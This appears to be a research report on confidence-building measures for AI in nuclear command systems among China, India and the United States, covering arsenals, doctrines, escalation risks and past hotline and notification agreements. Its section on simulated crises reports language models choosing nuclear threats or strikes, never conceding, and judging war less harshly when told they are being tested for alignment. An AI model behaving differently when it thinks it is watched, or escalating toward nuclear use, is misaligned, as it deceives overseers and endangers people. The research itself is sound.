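# Confidence-building measures on AI and nuclear weapons among China, India and the United States

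## What are confidence-building measures, and where does AI meet nuclear weapons?

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that rival states take to lower the risk of misreading one another, such as a warning before a missile test, a telephone line between two capitals or a published statement of policy. China, India and the United States all have nuclear weapons and are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their armed forces. Some of this software is in or near the systems that would detect a nuclear attack, help leaders choose a response and transmit their orders. Researchers and some officials have therefore begun asking whether confidence-building measures could keep one state's software from alarming another state or misleading its own commanders. No known confidence-building measure on AI and nuclear weapons includes all three countries.

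### Confidence-building and arms control

Confidence-building measures are "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension", and to build trust between countries. Puscas quotes this standard definition in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The term entered diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states agreed in Helsinki to exchange information about major military activities. A state can adopt such a measure alone, with one rival or with many. States use these measures to correct false impressions that could turn a dispute into war by mistake, and they can do so without settling the dispute itself.

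Under a confidence-building measure, a government agrees only to tell others something about its weapons or to handle them predictably. It can keep building missiles at the same rate. Arms control, by contrast, restricts the weapons themselves. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, capped the warheads each country could deploy and required both to exchange data about them. It expired in February 2026 with no successor. Confidence-building measures usually don't involve inspections, but the distinction is not absolute, since European states agreed on verifiable measures in Stockholm in 1986.

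A confidence-building measure can be as modest as advance notice of a missile test. In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile from Hainan Island. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China told the United States, France and some other countries beforehand, which surprised observers. It did not tell Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer. The notice put no limit on Chinese missiles, and China could withhold the next one, but it gave the governments that received it a reason not to mistake the test for an attack.

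Governments disagree about the value of confidence-building measures. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, some have insisted that the measures must not replace binding law, while others treat them as a goal in their own right. Puscas concedes that the measures have often fallen short of their aims. She thinks they work when the parties share an interest and can carry out the procedure, and that in a new field they can help states agree on what key terms mean. Such agreement matters a good deal for AI, because there is no common definition of "human control" or even "AI".

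### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass on orders. Specialists divide NC3 in different ways, but six steps are enough to show where AI could be used. The table gives possible examples and does not describe equipment that any of the three states has in service.

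| Step | What happens | One way AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up a launch | Software learns to tell a missile's heat from a fire or from sunlight on cloud |
| Assessing | Officers judge whether the attack is real, and how large | A program combines satellite and radar data and estimates the probability of an attack |
| Advising | Staff put options before the leader | A model predicts the outcome of each option and ranks them |
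| Authorising | The leader, or a small group, gives or withholds the order | A program issues the order itself once certain conditions hold |
| Transmitting | The order travels to the crews | Software reroutes the message around jammed or broken links |
| Executing | Crews launch the weapon and it flies to its target | Software on board steers the missile around defences |

Automation is attractive because time is short. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. China's new warning satellites can reportedly detect such a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, according to a US Department of Defense assessment cited in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Large radars on the ground can then confirm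 the alert. Russia and the United States also follow the principle that two independent kinds of sensor must agree before anyone authorises a retaliatory launch. Everything else, from assessment to firing the weapon, has to fit into the remaining minutes. Software that sorts the data faster would give the people involved more time to think, provided it does so correctly.

Authorising a launch is also more gradual than it appears in the table. Kristensen and colleagues cite analysts who describe six stages of Chinese alert. Missile bases move from everyday readiness through three rising classes of preparation. They then receive a preparatory order with precise timings, and fire only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body. AI could inform the decision to go up a stage long before anyone considers the final order, and an adversary watching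 the bases might react to that change alone.

### Software that advises and machines that launch

Only one entry in the table, the program that issues the order, takes the choice away from people. The examples under sensing, assessing and advising are decision support, meaning software that sorts information, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision. The examples under transmitting and executing help carry out a decision that someone has already made.

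Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many NC3 systems already. They assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting when parts will fail, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces, and that it has no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Their assumption is informed but unconfirmed, because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

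Automated launch is easier to describe than AI decision support and probably easier to renounce, since no leader gains much by giving up the power to decide. Suppose a screen shows an officer a 97 per cent probability of attack. If the same program chose which sensor readings to display, and the officer has four minutes, the officer has little basis for doubting the figure. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A state can thus leave the decision to a person while software determines most of what that person believes. US policy takes some account of this. SIPRI's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey from February 2026, cites the 2022 US commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing"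 covers some steps before the order itself, though which ones is open to dispute, and the three states describe human control differently.

AI also meets nuclear weapons outside NC3, in dual-capable systems, which are missiles, aircraft and other platforms that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China and India field dual-capable missiles, and all three states have dual-capable aircraft. An AI guidance or planning tool built for the conventional version of a missile may work equally well for the nuclear version. An opponent who sees the missile coming cannot tell which version it is.

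### Three arsenals

The three forces differ greatly in size. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Policy on first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | No pledge |
| China | 620 | about 34 | Pledge without conditions |
| India | 190 | about 12 | Pledge, with an exception for biological or chemical attack |

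The United States holds another 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantling, bringing its total to 5,042. China's arsenal is about a sixth the size of the American stockpile, and India's is about a twentieth. China's is growing faster than any other, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Other recent publications give the same numbers, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates come from some of the same people. Kristensen and Korda helped produce both the July 2026 estimate of 620 Chinese warheads and the Federation of American Scientists' figure of up to 190 Indian warheads, reported by Telangana Today (2026). Kristensen and colleagues warn that government and private estimates of China's forces can reinforce one another. To reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 Chinese warheads from the forces they can observe, they have to assign up to 160 warheads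 to new silos, but their satellite research has not revealed widespread loading of missiles there. They are more confident in their figures for China than for India, and most confident in those for the United States.

The small deployed figures for China and India are the most uncertain in the table, and they may matter most for warning and speed. Both countries have traditionally stored warheads apart from their launchers, so they could not fire within minutes and would have time to discover that an alarm was false. Kristensen and Korda now think that China may keep a few warheads with operational units and that India may occasionally send about a dozen to sea on one submarine. China is also building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before an incoming strike lands. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China's new silos and drills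 do not prove it has adopted this posture, and might serve only to protect its forces from a surprise attack.

### Three doctrines

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", and it repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper. Not all foreign governments believe it. Chinese officials have said in private that China might respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would consider first use if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival. Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the government has departed from the policy, but they judge that both China and the United States appear to keep the option of striking first in a war over Taiwan.

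India adopted a no-first-use policy after its 1998 nuclear tests, and its government recently restated the policy to Parliament. According to NTI, an American organisation that tracks nuclear arsenals, the policy has an exception that allows India to use nuclear weapons in response to a major biological or chemical attack. *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma* (Kulkarni, 2022) describes a threat of "massive retaliation" that covers attacks on Indian forces anywhere as well as on Indian territory.

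The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. The Biden administration considered such a pledge in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review but rejected it, reasoning that rivals' non-nuclear weapons could also cause strategic-level damage. American doctrine is now unsettled. The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, and in August 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) treated the administration's nuclear strategy review as still to come. In early October the Pentagon was working to give the president more nuclear options in regional conflicts, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

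A no-first-use pledge makes AI in warning systems less worrying in one respect, because a state that intends to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation has less reason to hurry. But the pledge does not protect against a false alarm, because a government that wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack can fire first while thinking it is retaliating.

### The strategic chain

Kulkarni, summarising a workshop of experts from the region, describes a "strategic chain" in which China responds to the nuclear capabilities of the United States and Russia, India responds to those of China, and Pakistan responds to those of India. India is developing longer-range missiles that can reach targets throughout China, but its rivalry with Pakistan, which has about 170 warheads, still shapes its planning. In May 2025 Indian forces struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though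 both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. Having both China and Pakistan as rivals makes India's stated aim of a "credible minimum deterrent" awkward, because a force large enough to be credible against China may not look minimal to Pakistan.

Advances in AI, like new missiles, can set off a chain of reactions from one country to the next. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued in 2018 that American progress in using AI to track mobile missile launchers was making China doubt its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If China responds with more missiles or faster warning systems, India has to consider what those mean for its own forces, whatever China intended.

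Some experts at the workshop preferred to speak of two unequal pairs, China with India and India with Pakistan, rather than a chain. China concentrates on the United States and does not publicly treat India as a nuclear threat. Its concern about India has more to do with India's closeness to Washington. India and China have no official nuclear dialogue. The chain therefore describes India's worries reasonably well, but it is less useful for understanding what would persuade China to join talks.

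### An awkward group of three

The three states are a useful group because China is arming mainly against the United States, and India, which is anxious about China, reacts to what China builds. An understanding between China and only one of the other two would address only one of these relationships. The group is still incomplete, as Russia and Pakistan are also part of this chain of reactions.

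India's legal status is a further difficulty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a device before 1967, including the United States and China. India tested in 1974 and has never joined the treaty. China does not accept India as a legitimate nuclear state or, Kulkarni writes, as an equal partner for discussing nuclear issues. Formal three-way talks on nuclear weapons could therefore look like Chinese recognition of India's nuclear status. The three countries cannot use the treaty's own meetings instead, because India is not a party. Those meetings have also struggled to produce agreement. The review conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

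The weakness of confidence-building measures is an advantage here. The three governments can each publish a similar statement about AI, on the same day or a year apart, without signing a joint document or taking a position on India's status.

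## How could AI lead to nuclear use that nobody intended?

In most of the accidents that worry researchers, a person still gives the order to fire, but AI has left that person with a false picture of the situation, too little time to decide or a reason to fear waiting. Researchers have no real cases to study, so the available evidence comes from Cold War history, psychology experiments and simulated crises. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviews the arguments on both sides and judges that the military use of AI is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on the nuclear balance.

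### False warning

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. If he had trusted the system, Soviet leaders would have had minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Oko did not use machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

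A machine-learning program that recognises attacks has to learn from examples. Horowitz points out that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks, so the program's designers would have to simulate them. The program might then pass every test, because the tests come from similar simulations, and still fail on a real event nobody thought to simulate. An enemy or a third party could also hack the system or feed it false signals. In either case, the screen shows an attack, the officer passes the warning up, and the leader fires in the belief that this is retaliation. Petrov broke that sequence by not passing the warning up. A state that trusts its software completely may post fewer officers like him, or take them out of the process.

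The error can also start well outside the nuclear forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. Suppose an image-recognition program mislabels a convoy of lorries as missile launchers. A second program counts the "launchers" in its estimate of enemy readiness, and a third uses that estimate to rank possible responses. Each program uses the previous output as if it were correct. Shanahan, a retired American general, is especially concerned that the leader who receives the final assessment may not know that AI contributed to it.

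### Automation bias and the arithmetic of alarms

Petrov doubted his equipment, but people often don't. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then received advice that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young adults from nine countries who had done the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the young adults followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 per cent of trials.

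The cadets changed their answers after advice about half as often as the public (6.5 per cent of the time against 11.6 per cent), which suggests that training helps. But they changed them almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as sensible, since tested systems usually deserve more trust. The same tendency would be less reassuring in a nuclear warning centre, because the testing would have used simulated attacks. The experiment is also limited because its participants were students looking at pictures of aircraft, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

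Distrusting a correct system can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Simply telling officers to doubt the machine therefore won't solve the problem. They need to know how often it is wrong, which is hard to establish for an event as rare as a nuclear attack.

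A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks, and they raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Now suppose that AI cuts the false alarms tenfold and changes nothing else. Over a million such days, the results would be roughly these:

| | Existing sensors | With AI |
|---|---|---|
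| Real attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks detected | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99 of 1,099, or 9% | 99 of 199, or 50% |

The AI system is much better, but half its alarms are still false. An officer using the old equipment who assumed every alarm was false would have been right ten times out of eleven. The AI system gives false alarms so rarely that an officer might serve for years without seeing one, and might reasonably come to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

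AI's tenfold cut in false alarms would reduce the danger as long as the share of them that officers believe rose less than tenfold. If officers used to believe 5 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms and now believe half of the 100, they pass on 50, the same number as before. The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 per cent of the AI system's alarms would be real.

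Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is a strong protection if they fail independently. Two of the older sensors, each giving a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, would both give one on the same day about once in a million days, and about 99 per cent of their joint alarms would be real. But if the same software interprets both sets of data, and a tenth of its false alarms appear on both screens, joint false alarms rise to about 100 in a million days. The share of joint alarms that are real then falls to roughly half, though an officer who saw the two screens agree would think the warning confirmed.

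### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent. In a conventional war, that speed may make the losing side's leaders fear that they will lose their forces, or their own lives, before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz writes that they might prepare for this by adopting launch on warning or by giving local commanders advance permission to fire. Both remove checks that might otherwise stop a mistake.

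The Soviet Union built something of this kind without AI. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would try to contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed, but Soviet planners clearly wanted it because they feared an attack that would kill the leadership first.

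Time pressure also makes people rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning, so they are more likely to accept whatever the software proposes. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial, warns that an algorithm may give commanders a menu of responses that leaves out more imaginative ones. A commander offered three kinds of strike, for example, may not think of calling the other country's government.

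### Finding the weapons meant to survive

Mobile missiles and submarines give a state its second-strike capability because they are hard to find. AI could make them easier to find. Drones can watch roads for long periods, seabed sensors can detect submarines in narrow passages, and software can combine the reports quickly enough to follow a target almost in real time. This ability is dangerous even if nobody uses it to attack, because a government that thinks its missiles will soon be visible has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, before it loses them, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to strike even earlier.

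According to SIPRI, the Tsinghua scholars who wrote in 2018 about China's fears for its mobile launchers also argued that AI could create danger just by making a country's retaliation less credible, even if the country could still retaliate. They listed ways for the defender to respond, such as attacking the enemy's detection equipment, generating data that fools its algorithms, and deception. These measures help protect the weapons, but the scholars conceded that they also make misjudgement and accidental escalation more likely. An American commander whose satellites suddenly went blind over China could not easily tell whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to launch them. If Chinese surveillance improved, India would face the same choice between protecting its weapons and avoiding these risks.

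Horowitz doubts that the search will succeed soon. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved, while the defender did everything it could to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and cannot communicate easily. Watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors and better batteries, as well as better software. These are strong reasons to doubt that an attacker would have the physical capability, but they do less to ease a government's fear, because it plans for what its rival might be able to do in ten years and cannot inspect the rival's software to find out.

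### Missiles and drones that an opponent misreads

Dual-capable missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so a warning officer may not know which kind is approaching, and AI could hide that uncertainty. A program classifying such a missile in flight has only indirect clues, such as its launch base or apparent target, but its answer may still appear on the screen as an exact percentage. The defender may then prepare nuclear forces, and the attacker's software will detect the preparations but not the mistake that caused them.

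Uncrewed systems make it harder to tell whether a border crossing was deliberate. When a piloted aircraft crosses a border, the other side can assume that someone on board made a decision or an error, and can try to reach them by radio. When a drone crosses, the other side has to guess whether a commander sent it, its software chose the route or its navigation failed. An Arms Control Today editorial considers a worse case, in which autonomous weapons attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. It says India launched "such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no evidence that AI selected the targets.

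A state could go further and put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. The usual example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that President Putin described in 2018, although experts dispute how close it is to service. Without a crew, nobody on board can notice that something is wrong. American commanders have been wary of this. While the B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for an aircraft with both nuclear and conventional missions.

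### Fabricated images and messages

An adversary could also cause any of these errors deliberately. Shanahan describes an adversary who fabricates audio or video of a leader making a statement in a crisis, or uses a language model to write disinformation for a particular audience. That audience might be the public, analysts who watch for signs of war, or soldiers reading what appear to be internal messages.

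A fake of this kind would do more harm as apparent confirmation of another warning, since a video alone would probably not start a war. If a radar operator has an unclear signal and a recording then appears of the enemy's president announcing an attack, each seems to confirm the other. Experts might expose the recording within a day, but a state that launches on warning has only minutes to decide. A third party that would gain from a war between two other states could also make such a recording, and the victim might then retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with it. Shanahan's examples are hypothetical, and this is the least tested of the mechanisms.

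### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no known role in launching nuclear weapons, but Shanahan thinks they may be a more immediate danger than they seem. Staff officers can use them for everyday analysis, and the results may enter nuclear planning without being labeled as AI-generated. Several researchers have therefore tested how commercial models respond to nuclear crises.

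The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied some of the wording and the country that the model was advising. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The share of answers that were a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

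The inconsistency of the answers may matter more than the averages. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see.

The advice also depended on the country being advised. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest figure of the nine nuclear-armed states. India's figure was the third lowest, and China's was just below the United Kingdom's. The researchers decline to call this bias, because the countries' real doctrines differ. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

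*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports much higher figures. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by randomly replacing a move with a more violent one. No model ever chose any of the eight available moves that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

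One study found nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and another found it in 95 per cent of games, partly because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players each, so there were some 31 chances for a nuclear strike. If each chance carried an independent 2 per cent risk, 47 per cent of games would contain at least one strike. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the models and from the games themselves, in which each side faces an opponent who keeps escalating.

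The design of a war game can affect whether AI players escalate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a simulated border crisis that they ran with AI players at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. The cause remains uncertain because they ran each version only a few times and let players write any move instead of choosing from a list. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, favour a different explanation, which is that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down.

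The language a model works in can also affect whether it chooses to launch nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a game in which one side has nuclear weapons, the other cannot retaliate and launching always wins. The instructions did not mention morality or civilians, so high launch rates are no surprise. Five of the models launched in at least 68 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to launch. When its side was already winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese but not Chinese or Hindi, so the effect of using those two languages is unknown.

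All such tests call for caution for another reason: a model that looks restrained when told it is in a safety test may be less restrained in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Across 12,800 answers, adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Scores fell for all 20 models.

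None of these experiments reproduces real NC3. They leave out the trained crews, the secret sensor data, the procedures for confirming an order and the leader who can ignore the advice. A military version of a model would also have its own instructions and documents, and might behave differently. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same scenarios to people, so the models' rates of 8 to 23 per cent cannot be compared with a human rate. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. The escalation rates therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The experiments do give good reason not to treat one answer from a general-purpose model as a considered judgement, since the answer can change with a deadline, a stated goal, the language used or a second attempt.

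### The case that AI can steady a crisis

Both Chinese and American authors have argued that AI could make nuclear war less likely. The Tsinghua scholars had fears about mobile launchers, but they also wrote that better reconnaissance would give more credible information to distrustful rivals, who otherwise have to guess at each other's intentions. They thought that states could deal with some of the instability by technical means, such as strengthening missile silos to withstand a first strike. SIPRI cites another Chinese academic, at Dalian Maritime University, who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Both publications add that AI could help verify disarmament.

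Horowitz adds that recognising a launch more quickly could give leaders back some of the decision time they have lost to faster missiles. He also doubts many of the alarming scenarios, because commanders want weapons that work, test them at length and dislike giving up control, especially of nuclear weapons. Software might also prevent some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. Even uncrewed nuclear platforms could be stabilising for a country with few weapons if they stayed at sea or in the air for months and so made its ability to retaliate more secure.

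The argument is stronger for warning than for reconnaissance. A more reliable warning system mostly helps its owner avoid a mistake, which also benefits its rivals. Reconnaissance can reassure one side and frighten the other, because a satellite image showing that China's launchers are in their garrisons also shows where to aim. Its effect depends on whether the observed country believes enough of its weapons would survive an attack.

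In a related argument, Horowitz theorizes that states confident of their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI, and that insecure states will take more. If he is right, the pressure to automate would be greatest in countries whose forces are small or easy to find. American efforts to track Chinese launchers could then encourage China to build the kind of hurried warning system that Washington least wants.

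## What do existing agreements between rivals show?

Hostile governments have used confidence-building measures for more than sixty years. Some have kept working through invasions and the end of arms control treaties, while governments dropped others at the first serious quarrel. None was written for AI, but their record shows what rivals will keep doing for each other when relations are at their worst.

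### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. Both governments had already suggested a faster link, but Moscow would accept one only as part of a sweeping disarmament plan. That December the United States proposed that states adopt such measures one at a time, and in June 1963 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline. It connected teleprinters by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language and promised to keep the link running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Washington used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to keep Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

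In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping into each other and their aircraft were making threatening passes. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks and required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance and each side to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Complaints went through naval attachés, and the navies met every year to review them. The agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet. Naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to their practical approach and the lack of political attention.

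The annual review nearly lapsed in 1980 (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan, and the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations in one month, after they harassed an American ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the meeting in Moscow. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach and demand a new negotiation. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme to show their displeasure.

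John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. American pilots had in turn changed how they approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he reported that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. Lehman had an interest in praising the agreement, and nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without it, but the specific changes on both sides are good evidence that the meetings affected behaviour. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting as late as May 2021.

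The next agreement covered missile tests. The *Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (1988) requires at least 24 hours' notice before either side launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and it stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no second message. For a launch from a submarine, the sender can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's exact position secret. Negotiators had drafted these rules for START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. In mid-May 1988 the American secretary of state proposed turning them into a separate agreement, and he and his Soviet counterpart signed it on 31 May, three years before START was completed.

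The separation has mattered a good deal since. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, but its deputy foreign minister said a few weeks later that Russia would keep sending launch notices, according to Interfax's *Russian-U.S. Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 still valid*. Both countries were still honouring the agreement in August 2026, six months after New START expired, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) notes. The notices also continued while regular contact between senior commanders was suspended, from autumn 2021 to February 2026 according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

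A launch notice helps only if it reaches radar crews. In January 1995, Norway told Russia and other countries that it would launch a scientific rocket, but Russian officials did not tell their radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile from an American submarine, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they could establish that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

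### The United States and China

By 2015 the United States and China had, on paper, most of the kinds of confidence-building measures that the United States and the Soviet Union had developed during the Cold War. A 1998 agreement set up yearly military talks on safety at sea and in the air. A telephone link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. In 2014 the two countries signed one memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on how ships should behave when they meet. They added rules for aircraft in 2015.

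These channels worked badly in emergencies. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the American ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cut off the maritime talks and other military channels (Defense News, 2024). While Chinese forces were firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan that week, senior Chinese officers did not return the Pentagon's calls. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call the same day, but China refused, later saying that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

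The US and Chinese presidents agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. Policy talks between the defence ministries resumed in January 2024, after what Stars and Stripes (2024) calls a two-year suspension. Maritime talks resumed in Hawaii that April.

The rules for encounters do not seem to have changed behavior much either. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. This is one side's count, and China blames the American flights themselves.

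That complaint helps explain why a similar set of agreements did so much less. Chinese officers have long argued that the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China's coast, and that rules making these operations safer would encourage more of them. If Beijing wants the Americans to feel at risk, it has a reason to leave calls unanswered. Moscow had its own crews to protect, because the Soviet navy of the 1970s sailed all over the world and Soviet bombers flew out to meet American exercises. The wording of the agreements also differed. The hotline memorandum obliged each government to deliver the other's messages, while a call between defence ministers requires both to agree to talk.

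### How much notice China gives

China's two recent missile tests over the Pacific show how a confidence-building measure works when one side decides each time whether to apply it. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) report in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* that China gave the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France less than 24 hours' notice of the September 2024 test. Kristensen and colleagues say that Japan received none. The two accounts may differ over whether to count as notice a Chinese warning about falling space debris, which reached Japan's coast guard before the launch but did not mention a missile.

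Accounts of the American reaction also differ. Rodgers and colleagues write that all five governments criticised China's handling of the notices. Mothership's *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire* (2024) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who called the warning "a good thing" and asked for more regular notices.

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile about 7,300 kilometres into the South Pacific. Rodgers and colleagues report that Australia had about 23 hours' notice, while the United States and Japan had only a few hours. An American official later said there was "only two hours' notice at best", according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). A Chinese diplomat replied that the notice was sufficient and showed goodwill. Chinese navigation warnings also covered a second launch, from the Bohai Sea, that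 never took place. That missile would probably have flown over Japan.

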